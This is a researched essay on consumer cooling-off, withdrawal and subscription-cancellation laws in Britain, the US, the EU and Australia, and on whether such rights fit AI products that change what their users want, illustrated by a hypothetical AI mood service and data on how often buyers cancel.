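# Consumer cooling-off rights and easy-cancellation rules as models for reversible AI interventions

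## What these consumer rights do and why they are compared with AI interventions

A cooling-off right, also called a withdrawal right, is a legal right to cancel a contract within a fixed time after signing it, without giving a reason and with little or no penalty. For example, someone who buys a vacuum cleaner from a door-to-door seller on Monday can use this right to cancel by letter on Wednesday. The period for cancelling, called the window, is fourteen days in the European Union for most purchases made online or on the doorstep.

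A waiting period is a compulsory delay before a decision takes effect. Some US states make a couple wait a day or more between collecting a marriage licence and marrying. A withdrawal right differs because it applies after the buyer has made a contract and, often, received the goods.

With subscriptions, customers often lose money by doing nothing. A negative option is a sales term that treats the customer's silence as consent to further charges. For example, a free month of a streaming service becomes a paid subscription unless the customer cancels. An easy-cancellation rule requires the seller to make ending a subscription at least as easy as starting it, so a gym that signs up members on its website could not require them to cancel at the front desk. The rule has no time limit and limits how hard it is to cancel in the fifth year as well as the first week.

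Lawmakers wrote these rules with purchases such as encyclopedias and magazine subscriptions in mind. The rules are relevant to AI because some AI products may be preference-changing interventions, meaning products, services or treatments that alter what their users want, including whether they want to stop using them. A mild case would be a chatbot that someone tries out of curiosity and two weeks later misses whenever it is offline. If people can undo the purchase of a vacuum cleaner, it seems reasonable to let them undo such an intervention too. How far the comparison holds depends largely on what the rules were meant to do.

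### From the Molony report to the FTC rule

The doorstep withdrawal right is about sixty years old. In July 1959 the British government set up a committee under the barrister J. T. Molony to review consumer protection, and it reported in July 1962 (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1962). The review covered hire purchase, in which a customer hires goods, pays by instalments and owns them at the end. The trade was very large. Lord Drumalbyn, the minister who presented the resulting bill to the House of Lords, put the outstanding instalments on hire purchase and similar credit at £934 million (Hansard, *Hire-Purchase (No. 2) Bill*). The committee proposed a 72-hour "cooling-off period" for agreements that customers signed at home.

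The proposal was hard to reconcile with the ordinary rule that a signature is binding. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) quotes the committee's members calling the idea of letting one party cancel a finished bargain "novel and not inherently attractive". They still recommended it, with customers in mind whom they considered mostly ignorant and credulous, and salesmen they considered unscrupulous.

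Parliament agreed in 1964 and passed a new Hire-Purchase Act. In England and Wales, Part I of the Act gave customers who signed a credit agreement anywhere other than trade premises four days to cancel, counted from the day a copy arrived by post. The law journal article *Hire-Purchase Reformed* notes that the Act came into operation on 1 January 1965.

The bill let buyers cancel only if they had signed away from trade premises. Lord Lucas of Chilworth challenged the minister on this limit during the Lords debate, pointing out that a man who signed for a £2,000 car in a showroom could not cancel, while a man who signed for the same car at home had four days to do so. Lord Drumalbyn conceded that shops had glib salesmen too, but argued that a general right would be disproportionate because it would interfere with an enormous number of sales. Edward Heath gave what seems the better reason when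 he presented the bill to the Commons, saying that a shopper has gone to the shop voluntarily (Hansard, 1964).

American states quickly adopted cooling-off periods. An early law, the Michigan Legislature's *Home Improvement Finance Act* (1965), covered only home-improvement contracts paid by instalments and gave homeowners until 5 p.m. on the next business day to cancel. By 1972 thirty-three states had some cooling-off law. On 18 October of that year the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a national rule giving buyers three business days to cancel most doorstep purchases of $25 or more. The FTC's statement of reasons in the Federal Register (1972), the US government's official journal, traces the idea to the British committee. *The FTC's Door-to-Door Sales Rule* (1975) states that the rule took effect on 7 June 1974.

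### Why it mattered that the salesman left

The FTC heard fairly consistent complaints at its hearings in Washington and Chicago in March 1971. Many people found it harder to get a salesman to leave their home than to sign, whereas in a store they could have walked out. Richard Givens, the attorney in charge of the FTC's New York office, added that a salesman could pressure customers by pointing to the trouble he had taken to come, and could plausibly say that a promised discount would lapse if he had to come back.

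One couple wrote to the commission about a young man who called at 8:30 one evening to sell them an encyclopedia, which they had not meant to buy for several years. They signed for $500 at 11:30. They said they were tired by then and their judgement was "anything but good". By morning, the salesman had gone home, they had slept, and they were reproaching themselves. Nothing in their letter suggests that they had learned anything new about the encyclopedia overnight.

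The central argument for the cooling-off right is that it lets buyers reconsider a purchase once the sales pressure has lifted, and lets that later judgement decide whether the sale stands. A legal aid office in South Carolina told the commission that a salesman's psychological manipulation of the buyer "frequently wears off within a short period of time", and the Wisconsin Department of Justice called the window a "decompression" period.

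European lawyers reached much the same position. Heiderhoff (2012), in *Doorstep Selling*, describes an "element of surprise" in which an unprepared customer may sign to get rid of the caller or to do him a favour. Heiderhoff also responds to the Molony committee's discomfort, arguing that a right to withdraw does not weaken the principle that contracts bind, because only a freely made contract deserves to bind. The European directive of 1985 accordingly set a minimum withdrawal period of seven days.

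Supporters also made arguments that do not depend on the buyer's judgement recovering. One was about information. The Reverend George Gerber bought a sewing machine at the door, and the next day he looked at an advertisement he had filed away and found that he had paid exactly twice what another company was asking. Senator Frank Moss, whom Sovern also quotes, argued that the right would deter sellers from rushing buyers, since there is little point in doing so if the purchase has to make sense to the buyer after mature reflection.

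Still, the commission clearly thought that salesmen changed what people wanted as well as what they knew. It described sales pitches designed to create a desire for something the buyer might not need or be able to afford. It also cited a 1970 study by the researcher Jolson, which found that consumers bought 80 percent of their direct-sale items only because a salesman called, in the sense that they would not otherwise have bought them in the near future. That figure alone is weak evidence of harm, since people are sometimes glad to have bought something they hadn't thought of buying. But about half of the consumers in the study had regretted such a purchase and met substantial resistance when they tried to cancel.

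The economists Rekaiti and Van den Bergh, in a passage quoted by Sovern, later stated the condition for a cooling-off window to work. Before it closes, the buyer's perception of risk must have returned to normal, and the buyer's utility function (what the buyer prefers, and how strongly) must have returned to what it is without the sales technique. The window therefore has to last longer than the technique's influence, and for a salesman's visit, three days may well be enough.

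Whether the right worked in practice was less clear than the FTC claimed. The commission cited state officials and consumer groups who reported a dramatic fall in complaints after their states passed cooling-off laws, and it said these reports proved the remedy effective. But complaints could have fallen for several reasons. Sovern finds the evidence unclear on how common the abuses were and whether a cooling-off law could cure them, and sellers in Sovern's survey said few customers cancelled. The FTC still treats sales in the home as a special case. Its *Trade Regulation Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes* (2015) raised the price threshold to $130 for sales at places such as fairgrounds and hotels, but left it at $25 for sales in the buyer's home because consumers were still making the same kinds of complaints as in 1972.

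### Contract, property and person

"Undoing" a purchase can mean at least three things, and it helps to keep them apart.

The contract is the easy part to undo, because it exists only in law and a legal declaration can remove it. Under the British Act of 1964, an agreement the customer had cancelled was "deemed never to have had effect". Any guarantee that a relative or friend had given for the payments ended too.

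Cancelling a sale also means returning the goods and the money. The cancellation form that the FTC made sellers hand out is mostly about these returns. The seller must return the buyer's payments, and anything the buyer traded in, within ten business days. The buyer must make the goods available at home in substantially as good condition as when they arrived. Under the British Act, the customer had to take reasonable care of the goods for up to twenty-one days and could keep them until the deposit was returned. Reversal here is only approximate, since a carpet that people have walked on for three days is slightly used. But both sides can see what has to go back and can put a price on what is missing.

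The last thing is the change in the person. The form requires the goods to come back in good condition, but neither it nor the Act mentions any change in the buyer. Lawmakers acted solely because of the salesman's effect on the buyer, and they expected that effect to fade by itself once he left the house. The law only had to keep the contract reversible and the money recoverable until it did.

To reassure traders, Lord Drumalbyn said that a trader who was unsure of a customer could withhold delivery until the cooling-off period had ended. The buyer would then reflect before receiving the product, which would make the withdrawal right close to a waiting period. He drew no conclusion about the buyer's state of mind, but if a product changes people through use, it makes a large difference whether they reflect before using it or while using it.

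### A mood service with a right to stop

Suppose a company sells an AI service for £30 a month. A user talks to it for half an hour each evening, and it improves their mood. Within two weeks the user also becomes attached to the service, which here means that they value it more because they have used it. The company offers a 14-day right to stop, which lets the user end the subscription, delete the account and get a full refund with one click, without giving a reason.

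The case is invented, and it deliberately assumes that the company advertises honestly and that the button works. Real services may well fall short, but including ordinary underhanded tactics would obscure the difficulty that matters here, which is the change in the user.

A right to stop seems like the natural safeguard for such a service. People cannot easily know in advance what it is like to be more cheerful in this way, or to have a piece of software they look forward to all afternoon. If they can leave freely, they can find out with little risk. Users can then decide for themselves whether a mood they buy by the month is good for them, so no regulator has to. Senator Moss's argument also seems to apply, since a company that loses money when unhappy customers leave has some reason not to make them unhappy. The change in the user is not necessarily a harm either, because somebody who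 pays for a better mood, gets it and wants to keep it may have made a good purchase.

Suppose a user cancels on day ten. The contract ends, the user gets the money back, and there are no goods to collect. But the refund doesn't undo any effect that ten days of use had on the user's moods and habits. That effect may fade, as the encyclopedia salesman's influence did, or the user may have some bad evenings missing the product.

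The user who does not click is the harder case. The couple with the encyclopedia recovered their usual judgement after the salesman went home, but the mood service is there every evening of the cooling-off period. Suppose the user said on the first day, "If I start staying in to talk to it, I'll want to stop." On day thirteen the user is staying in to talk to it and does not want to stop. The button still works, nobody has lied to the user, and there is no salesman in the living room. Does the right to stop still protect this user, and if so, does it protect the judgement from day one or the one from day thirteen?

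## How a statutory withdrawal window works

The company that sells the mood service gives its users more than most laws require. An American who subscribed on its website would have no right to withdraw under the federal cooling-off rule, which covers only sales solicited in person. A European would have fourteen days to withdraw, but the company could usually charge for the days already used. If the company sold the service as a single half-hour session, the European's right to withdraw could end when the session did.

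The American rule is the Federal Trade Commission's *Rule Concerning Cooling-Off Period for Sales Made at Homes*, the current version of a rule that dates from 1972. The European Union's rule is *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), which lawyers usually call the Consumer Rights Directive. Member states must write a directive into their national law. This one replaced the 1985 directive on doorstep selling, and it mostly stops member states from giving buyers more or less protection than it does.

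### Which sales count

The American rule applies when a seller personally solicits a sale and the buyer agrees to it somewhere other than the seller's place of business. This includes the buyer's home, even if the buyer invited the seller, as well as hotel rooms, restaurants, workplaces and dormitory lounges. The purchase must be mainly for personal, family or household use, but courses of instruction are covered whatever the buyer's reason for taking them.

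The rule excludes sales that the buyer has already negotiated in a shop, sales that take place entirely by mail or telephone, and sales of land, insurance or securities. In an emergency, such as when someone calls a plumber about a burst pipe, the buyer can waive the right to cancel, but only in a dated and signed statement, in their own handwriting, that describes the emergency. The handwriting requirement presumably stops sellers from printing the waiver on every contract.

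The European right covers "off-premises" contracts, which are roughly equivalent to American doorstep sales, and "distance" contracts, in which buyer and seller deal with each other only remotely. The fairly broad definition of off-premises includes a contract signed in a shop if the seller stopped the buyer in the street and led them straight there, and one signed on a coach trip the seller organised in order to sell things. Almost any purchase through a website or an app is a distance contract. The directive does not apply to healthcare, gambling, land or package holidays, among other things, and member states may exempt off-premises sales of up to €50.

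The directive also covers digital services that people receive in exchange for personal data instead of money, unless the company uses the data only to supply the service or to meet legal duties. It would therefore probably cover a free chatbot whose owner used people's conversations to target advertising.

For online purchases, this right needs a justification other than sales pressure, because no salesman is present. The preamble to a later amendment, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2011/83/EU* (2023), reasons that a remote buyer cannot get explanations or learn how complicated a product is in person. The window makes up for the buyer's missed chance to examine the product in a shop.

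The buyer uses the withdrawal window differently depending on the type of sale. After a doorstep sale, the buyer needs time away from the seller, and it doesn't much matter whether the goods have arrived. After an online sale, the buyer needs time to use the product and find out whether it is any good. The European right allows fourteen days for both. Member states may extend this to thirty days for contracts that result from uninvited home visits or sales excursions, if they are worried about aggressive or misleading selling.

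### When the clock starts

An American buyer can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the sale. Saturdays count as business days, but Sundays and federal holidays do not. Someone who signs on a Friday has until midnight on Tuesday, or on Wednesday if Monday is Labor Day. The delivery date does not change the deadline, so a buyer whose vacuum cleaner will arrive in two weeks has to decide based on the demonstration.

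In Europe, the start of the fourteen-day withdrawal period depends on what the buyer bought. For goods, it runs from the day the buyer takes physical possession. If items from one order arrive separately, it runs from the day the last one arrives. For regular deliveries, such as a monthly bag of coffee, it runs from the day the first one arrives. For services, and for digital content not supplied on a disc or other physical object, it runs from the day of the contract.

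The buyer of a kettle therefore has it for the whole window, but the buyer of a service may not receive any of it before the window closes. Someone who signs up on 1 March for an online course that begins on 20 March will have lost the right to withdraw by the first lesson. The mood service starts at once, so the window covers the first two weeks of use.

### What the seller must tell the buyer

Buyers have only three days to cancel, so the Federal Trade Commission regulates in some detail how sellers tell them about this right. When the buyer signs, the seller must provide a copy of the contract or a receipt in the language used for the sales pitch. A statement of the right to cancel must appear near the space for the signature, in bold type of at least ten points. The seller must also tell the buyer about the right aloud and provide two copies of a cancellation form, with the seller's address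 and the last date for cancelling already filled in.

The contract may not waive the buyer's right to cancel. The seller must also wait until midnight on the fifth business day before selling a finance company the buyer's promise to pay. Otherwise, a buyer who cancelled on the third day might find that they owed the finance company money.

In Europe the seller must give the notice before the contract binds the buyer. It covers the conditions for withdrawing, the time limit and the procedure, and includes a model withdrawal form. The directive supplies standard instructions, and a seller who fills them in correctly and gives them to the buyer has met most of this duty. The seller must also explain if the buyer has no right to withdraw or could lose it. If the two sides disagree about whether the buyer received the information, the seller has to prove that the buyer did.

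Buyers receive all of this information at or before signing, when many of them are probably thinking about the product. For financial services sold remotely, the 2023 directive also requires a later reminder of the right to withdraw if the buyer received the required information less than a day before the contract. The seller must send this reminder between one and seven days after the contract.

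### How the buyer withdraws

An American buyer cancels by mailing or delivering a signed and dated copy of the form or any other written notice, or by sending a telegram, before the deadline. A European buyer can use the model form or make any unequivocal statement, and only has to send it before the window closes. In a dispute, the buyer has to prove they sent it.

Online buyers in the EU now also have a "withdrawal button". The 2023 directive that requires it applies from 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in *‘Withdrawal button’ rule set to impact e-commerce in the EU* (2026) that most member states had written the requirement into national law by that week. De Smedt, in *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*, expects the directive to cover the vast majority of online sales to consumers in the EU.

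The procedure has four steps:

1. The buyer finds a function with the label "withdraw from contract here", or equally clear words. It must be prominent and stay available for the whole window.
2. The buyer enters or confirms their name, the contract they want to leave and an electronic address for the reply.
3. The buyer presses a second button, "confirm withdrawal".
4. The seller promptly sends an acknowledgement that records what the buyer submitted, with the date and time.

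Under the preamble, a buyer who has logged in should not have to identify themselves again, and a buyer who signed up on a website should not have to download an app to withdraw. The second button is there to prevent accidental withdrawals, so the mood service would need two clicks instead of one. The acknowledgement gives the buyer a dated record to use as proof. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function*, published by the Finnish office of the EU's network of consumer advice centres, notes that buyers can still withdraw by form or email.

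The European Union intends the withdrawal function to make withdrawing simpler and to make more people aware that they can do it. Both aims seem realistic for a buyer who already has doubts. However, the function is required only while the window is open. A subscriber who wants to stop in the fifth month can no longer withdraw and depends on the separate rules about ending subscriptions.

### Who returns what

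When a buyer in the United States cancels, the seller has ten business days to refund the buyer and say whether it will collect the goods or abandon them. If the buyer makes the goods available and the seller does not collect them within twenty days of the cancellation notice, the buyer may keep them or throw them away. A buyer who refuses to give up the goods still owes the full price.

In Europe, the seller must refund everything within fourteen days of hearing about the withdrawal, including the original delivery charge but not the extra cost of express delivery if the buyer chose it. The buyer has fourteen days to send the goods back and normally pays the postage. The seller can hold on to the refund until the goods arrive or the buyer shows proof of sending them.

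Under Article 14 of the directive, a buyer who withdraws pays for the goods' lost value only if the loss comes from handling them more than was necessary to establish their "nature, characteristics and functioning". A buyer who tries on a coat at home and returns it should get a full refund. If the buyer wears it to a wedding and spills wine on it, they can still withdraw, but the seller may deduct the lost value from the refund.

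It is harder to draw this line for a service, because a buyer can hardly test a language lesson without having some of it. The directive uses a simple proportion instead. If the buyer expressly asked for the service to start during the window and then withdraws, they owe

amount owed = total price × (service already provided ÷ full service under the contract).

Suppose the mood service costs €30 for thirty days and a user who asked for an immediate start withdraws after ten days. The user owes €10 and gets €20 back. If the total price was excessive, the amount owed is based on the market value of what the user received. If the user never expressly asked for an early start, they owe nothing.

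After withdrawing from a contract for a digital product, the buyer must stop using the product, and the company may close the account. The company must stop using material that the buyer created with the product and must let the buyer retrieve most of it on request. One of the exceptions covers material that the company has combined with other data and could separate only with disproportionate effort. A company that had trained a model on its customers' writing might well rely on that exception, although personal data fall under EU privacy law, which has its own rules on deletion.

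The amount the user owes depends only on how much of the service the company has provided. A user who found ten days of the service dull owes the same as one who, after ten days, finds it hard to spend an evening without it.

### If the seller gives no notice

Under the European directive, if the seller doesn't tell the buyer about the right to withdraw, the window stays open for another twelve months after it would normally have closed. If the seller supplies the information during those months, the buyer has fourteen days from receiving it to withdraw. The buyer also owes nothing for lost value or for any service the seller performed during the window. For financial services sold remotely, the window stays open indefinitely if the seller never tells the buyer about the right.

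The Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law for national courts, applied the rule on services in May 2023, in case C-97/22. A homeowner in Germany had hired a firm to rewire his house, under a contract made away from the firm's premises. The firm did not tell him that he could withdraw. After it finished the work and sent an invoice, he withdrew from the contract without paying. A German court asked whether he should at least pay for the value of the work, since he would otherwise get new wiring for free. The Court of Justice held that he owed nothing.

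The result is harsh on a firm that may have done the job well. But if the firm could have recovered the value of its work anyway, it would have lost very little by not telling the consumer about the right to withdraw. The ruling also shows that a withdrawal right can protect a consumer even when the work can't practicably be undone. The new wiring stayed in the walls, but the court could still decide who paid for it, and it put the whole cost on the seller.

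The American rule is weaker here because it has no clause that keeps the window open when a seller fails to hand over the forms. That failure is an unfair and deceptive practice, which the Federal Trade Commission can pursue. Some buyers may do better under state law, since the commission leaves state cooling-off laws in place unless they directly conflict with its rule, for example by giving buyers a weaker right or letting sellers charge a fee for cancelling.

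### Where the right ends early

Article 16 of the European directive lists thirteen exceptions to the right of withdrawal. In five of them, the consumer loses the right because of something that happens after the sale, even if the fourteen days have not run out.

| What the buyer bought | What takes the right away |
|---|---|
| A paid service | The seller finishes it, provided the buyer agreed to an early start and acknowledged that the right would end on completion |
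| Paid digital content, such as a downloaded film | The supply begins, provided the buyer agreed to this and acknowledged losing the right, and the seller confirmed it |
| Sealed goods that are unsuitable for return for health or hygiene reasons | The buyer breaks the seal |
| Sealed recordings or software | The buyer breaks the seal |
| Goods that mix inseparably with other things, such as heating oil poured into a half-full tank | The goods mix |

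The other exceptions have more varied reasons. Food that spoils quickly would be worthless by the time it came back. A tailor will struggle to resell a suit cut to one person's measurements. If a price follows the financial markets, a buyer could wait and withdraw only if it fell. Hotels and caterers keep a date free for a particular customer and may not be able to fill it if that customer withdraws. The list also covers public auctions, single copies of newspapers and urgent repairs that the customer asked for.

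Most of these exceptions cover cases where the seller would be left with something it could not resell or take back. The law protects the seller by ending the right to withdraw, often at the point where use becomes irreversible. A buyer who has watched a film cannot undo having watched it, and under the directive this is a reason not to refund them.

That seems fair for an ordinary film, but when a product changes its user, the right can be shortest where the buyer most needs it. Suppose an AI program rids someone of a fear of flying, or gives them a new fear, in one forty-minute session. If the customer has ticked the required consent box, they lose the right to withdraw when the session ends. A service that produced the same change over six months would leave them the full fourteen days.

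The right to withdraw also depends on how a company packages its product. The mood service replies to whatever the user types each evening, so it looks like a digital service, and the user would still have the right after the first session. If the company sold much the same thing as a set of recordings to download, it would probably count as digital content, and the right would end when the supply began, provided the user had given the necessary consent. The boundary is not always obvious. TLT, a British law firm, discusses streaming subscriptions such as Netflix under the heading of digital content in *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* (2026), although a subscriber might well think of Netflix as a service.

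The directive lets member states lift some of these exceptions when a contract results from an uninvited home visit or a sales excursion. The buyer may then be allowed to withdraw even from a completed service, a made-to-measure product or an unsealed hygiene product. This option does not extend to the exception for digital content. Lawmakers are apparently willing to make the seller bear a loss that would otherwise fall on the buyer when they suspect that the seller pushed the buyer into the contract.

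### Australia's ban on early supply and payment

When using a purchase would make it hard to undo, the law can delay use until the cancellation period ends. The Australian Consumer Law does this for many unsolicited sales. When a seller approaches a consumer uninvited, by telephone or away from business premises, and they agree on a purchase of more than A$100, the buyer generally has ten business days to cancel. During that time, the seller may not take payment, supply services, or deliver goods that cost more than A$500.

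For services and expensive goods, this requires the late delivery that Lord Drumalbyn had suggested to British traders as a precaution, and makes the withdrawal right much like a waiting period. The buyer has no deposit to recover and no goods to return, and can decide without having used the product.

People who are sure of what they want have to wait for it, and they may learn nothing about the product in the meantime. A buyer who does nothing also ends up with the contract, as in Europe and America, so the seller still benefits when buyers forget to act.

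EU member states could not copy the ban on supply for contracts covered by the Consumer Rights Directive. Article 9 forbids them from preventing buyers and sellers from carrying out their contracts during the window. The only exception lets them keep older national laws that stop sellers from collecting payment after an off-premises sale. The difference makes sense if the European window exists partly to let people try things out. Under a ban on early supply, someone who bought a kettle could not test it while they still had the right to withdraw, and would lose most of the window's benefit.

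### Free trials and renewals

A withdrawal window that opens only once, at the start, suits a single purchase better than a subscription. Many subscriptions begin with a free period, when the customer has little reason to think hard about the price, and the window may close before the first payment is due.

In case C-565/22, decided in October 2023, the EU Court of Justice considered a thirty-day free trial offered by Sofatutor, which runs online learning platforms for school pupils. The trial became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. An Austrian consumer association argued that customers should have a new right to withdraw when the paid period began. The court held that customers have the right only once, when they first sign up, as long as the company told them clearly and explicitly at that point that they would have to pay after the trial. If the company did not, they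 get a second right to withdraw when the paid period begins.

If a Sofatutor customer is clearly told the price at the start, the fourteen-day withdrawal period ends about halfway through the free trial. The customer can still cancel during the rest of the trial and pay nothing, but that protection comes from the terms of the trial and ends with it. A parent who notices the charge two days later cannot use the withdrawal right to get the money back. The court's reasoning is persuasive if the right is meant to make up for missing information, since a customer who knew the price from the start and has used the platform for a month is about as well informed as anyone could be. The reasoning is less persuasive if the problem is that people forget to cancel.

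Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* gives consumers the right to cancel a subscription during an initial window and again during any "renewal cooling-off period". TLT explains that a new fourteen-day window opens when a free or discounted trial becomes a full-price subscription, or when a contract renews for twelve months or longer. On the first day of the window, the seller must send a notice about the right, separate from any other information, in a form the customer can keep, so an email would qualify but a temporary in-app message would not.

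These renewal windows were not yet in force at the start of December 2026, and the detailed rules, in *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), were still a draft. They are due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will apply only to subscriptions that people take out once the relevant part of the Act is in force. Businesses had expected them to start in the spring, but the government brought the date forward in August. British consumers spend £1.6 billion a year on unwanted subscriptions, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *PM starts roll out of ‘everyday fixes’ on the cost of living* (2026).

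The British rules also handle irreversible use differently. At the start of a subscription to digital content, customers can still give up the right in exchange for immediate access. In a renewal window, the seller has to refund the unused part. Some businesses feared that customers would "binge and cancel", for example by watching a whole series in the first week after renewal and then asking for a refund, so they wanted refunds to depend on how much the customer had watched. The government rejected this as too complex, and expects unlimited-access services to divide the price by the number of days. If a streaming subscription renews for a year at £120 and the customer cancels after ten days, they should get back about £117, however much they have watched.

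Perishable and made-to-order goods get similar treatment. Current British law, like the European directive, gives buyers of these goods no right to withdraw. Under the new rules, someone who subscribes to a weekly box of vegetables will be able to cancel within fourteen days of signing up and get a full refund if no vegetables have arrived. If some have, the customer can still cancel, but the seller can deduct the value of those vegetables because they can't be returned.

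A renewal window lets people decide again after they have used the product, when they know far more about it than they did on the first day. This is a clear improvement for the parent who forgot about the learning platform. A user of the mood service who had taken a free month would also get a notice and a second chance to withdraw for a refund, but would be deciding after thirty evenings with the product. Without a free or discounted trial, the user would not get a second window, because monthly renewals do not open one.

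## How often buyers use withdrawal rights

In 1968 a marketing executive from the West Bend Company told a US Senate subcommittee that many more doorstep buyers would cancel if Congress gave them a legal right to do so. The company already let customers cancel before it shipped their goods, and fewer than 2 percent did. The executive expected some of the additional cancellations to come from people who signed an order intending to cancel it the next day.

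Sovern, who gathered the American evidence up to 2014, found that buyers hardly ever used withdrawal rights. A 2008 survey in the Australian state of Victoria found considerably more use. Part of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. A use rate can be the share of contracts that buyers cancel, or the share of people with the right who use it at least once. Surveys of sellers often report only the share of firms that remember any cancellations.

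### What American buyers and sellers reported

The first study, published in the Yale Law Journal in 1969, covered a Connecticut law that gave buyers one day to cancel. Its authors surveyed dealers, and about 44 replied, judging by the reported percentages. Seven said customers had used the right, and only two of the seven had seen it happen more than three times since the law took effect. Legal aid lawyers said no client had come to them before the day was up. The authors concluded that the one-day window "benefits consumers very little". However, about 90 percent of the dealers said they had let customers cancel before the law existed, so the law may not have changed much.

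In 1981, seven years after its three-day cooling-off rule took effect, the FTC paid for two surveys. In one, the Public Sector Research Group questioned more than 1,400 consumers. In the previous year, 16 percent of them had bought something from a doorstep seller, 31 percent at a sales party and 12 percent from a salesperson at work. None of them had used the rule to cancel.

Even if nobody in a sample used the right, some people in the country may have. If none of *n* randomly chosen people has done something, the true share is probably below 3/*n*. About 440 people in the sample had bought at sales parties, so the true use rate per buyer could have been as high as 3 ÷ 440, or about 0.7 percent a year, which is still very low.

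For the other survey, Walker Research interviewed 112 executives of direct-selling companies. A hundred of them estimated their cancellations, which came to 0.3 percent of all contracts. This is the most direct American figure for the share of contracts cancelled, but it is shaky. About a third of the executives either did not know whether their company had any cancellations or said that distributors handled them. The estimate also included customers who cancelled within three days under the company's own policy rather than under the rule.

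Very large companies probably dominated the total. The executives reported an average of 11,935 cancellations, which at a cancellation rate of 0.3 percent would mean about four million contracts per company. Among the 47 executives who reported any cancellations, the average rate was 6 percent, and seven apparently lost 20 percent or more of their sales within three days, even though the rate for the whole industry was close to zero.

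By 2010 doorstep sellers had become too scarce for Sovern to survey, so three research assistants telephoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period, nearly all of them home-improvement contractors. Two hundred businesses answered questions, 175 of them contractors and 25 of them gyms. The assistants also called forty debt-management companies, but none would talk.

Of the 200 firms, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel. Among these, 35 percent said that buyers never cancelled within three days, and another 29 percent said that fewer than 1 percent did. About 3 percent of the firms reported that 10 percent or more of their buyers cancelled. These percentages count each firm equally, regardless of how many customers it had.

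Sovern acknowledges the survey's weaknesses. Nine out of ten firms did not take part, and those that did may have been more conscientious than the rest, with fewer customers who wanted to cancel. The respondents also gave estimates, and sellers may tend to forget cancellations. Even so, if customers commonly used the right, sellers would have had to forget many cancellations for a third of firms to report that they had never seen a customer use it.

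### Telling buyers aloud

Sovern also asked the firms whether they told buyers aloud about the right to cancel or only gave written notice. Of the 51 that gave only written notice, 53 percent said that buyers never cancelled, compared with 27 percent of the 106 that also told buyers aloud. The difference was statistically significant.

A second comparison depends more on how Sovern sorted the answers. Among firms that gave only written notice, 80 percent reported that fewer than 1 percent of buyers cancelled, compared with 57 percent of firms that also told buyers of the right aloud. But eleven firms, all of which told buyers aloud, gave vague answers such as "very few", which Sovern counted as 1 to 5 percent. Counting those answers as under 1 percent would raise the 57 percent to about 67 percent and roughly halve the gap. This choice does not affect the comparison of firms with no cancellations.

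It is quite plausible that telling buyers aloud about their right to cancel leads more of them to use it. Many people do not read contracts, and a seller who mentions cancelling also signals that it is acceptable. One firm told the interviewers that it avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation". However, Sovern's survey cannot separate this effect from other differences between firms, because the firms chose whether to mention the right. For example, a contractor who goes through the whole contract with each customer may also keep better records or attract different customers. The FTC's doorstep rule already requires sellers to tell buyers about the right aloud, but many other American cooling-off laws require only written notice.

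Even among firms that told buyers orally about their right to cancel, only 14 percent reported that at least 5 percent of buyers cancelled. Better notice might therefore double cancellations and still leave them uncommon.

### Why Victoria looks different

The Australian evidence comes from *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009), a report by the state's consumer agency, Consumer Affairs Victoria. Interviewers telephoned 1,500 adults in mid-2008 and asked about the previous two years. They chose 600 at random and selected the other 900 to include enough people who had bought something with a cooling-off period, then weighted the answers to represent all adults in the state.

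In one survey, 19 percent of adults said they had used a cooling-off right. The figure fell to 8 percent after the researchers checked whether the law covered each purchase and whether the buyer had acted in time. Those excluded may have returned something under a warranty or a shop's money-back guarantee, which people easily confuse with a legal right to withdraw.

The 8 percent is a share of all adults, including those who had nothing to cancel. About 43 percent had either made a purchase that the law covered or cancelled one. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a use rate among the people affected:

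8 ÷ 43 ≈ 19 percent, or roughly one person in five.

The agency does not publish this ratio, and it is a rate per person over two years, not per contract. Someone who signed five contracts and withdrew from one counts fully as a user. The share of contracts that Victorians cancelled was therefore probably lower, but how much lower can't be calculated from the survey.

Still, the Public Sector Research Group also counted people and found none who had used their withdrawal rights, so different counting methods cannot explain the whole gap between zero and one in five.

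The kind of purchase probably explains some of it. Gas and electricity contracts made up 59 percent of the purchases that Victorians cancelled, and most of the rest were for things like telephone services. A household that withdraws from a contract with a new electricity company normally stays with the old one, so it keeps its supply and has nothing to send back. Of those who withdrew, 92 percent said it had cost them nothing. Rival sellers sometimes offered a better deal, too. A customer whom the agency calls Mandy signed up with a new energy supplier at the door, then withdrew after she rang her existing supplier and it made her a better offer.

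Victorians also had longer to decide, with ten days to withdraw from most sales made at the door or by telephone. Just under half of those who withdrew did so within three days of signing. The others would have been too late under the American rule, although some might have acted sooner with a shorter deadline.

The most common reason people gave, at about 53 percent, was that the deal was poor or would not benefit them. Another 35 percent said the seller had misled them or described the product badly, and only 12 percent said the seller had pressured them. People could give more than one reason, and someone who gave in to pressure may prefer to say that the price was bad. But the answers suggest that many buyers used the cooling-off period to learn more about the deal, as well as to recover from the sales pitch.

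In some trades, buyers in Victoria used the right as rarely as American buyers did. Retirement villages had to give people their documents at least 21 days before signing, and none of the operators interviewed could remember a resident cancelling in the three days after signing. Builders of new homes spent twelve to fifteen weeks on quotes, soil tests and drawings before the final contract. Between 20 and 25 percent of their customers pulled out during that time, so those who reached the five-day cooling-off period had mostly made up their minds.

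This matters for Sovern's survey because most of its respondents were also in the building trade. The Victorian agency did not study smaller building jobs, such as a new kitchen, which takes less planning than a new house. But if homeowners usually get several quotes and think for a week before they sign, a low cancellation rate among contractors is weak evidence of how often people cancel when they sign on the same evening that a seller comes to the door unannounced.

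### How sellers raise and lower the rate

The agency also arranged interviews with 22 traders, some of whom said that changing how they sold had changed how many customers cancelled. Sales staff at one telecommunications company had been reassuring hesitant customers that they could always cancel if they changed their minds, and about 20 percent of customers withdrew. After the company taught its staff to stop doing this, the figure fell to 5 percent.

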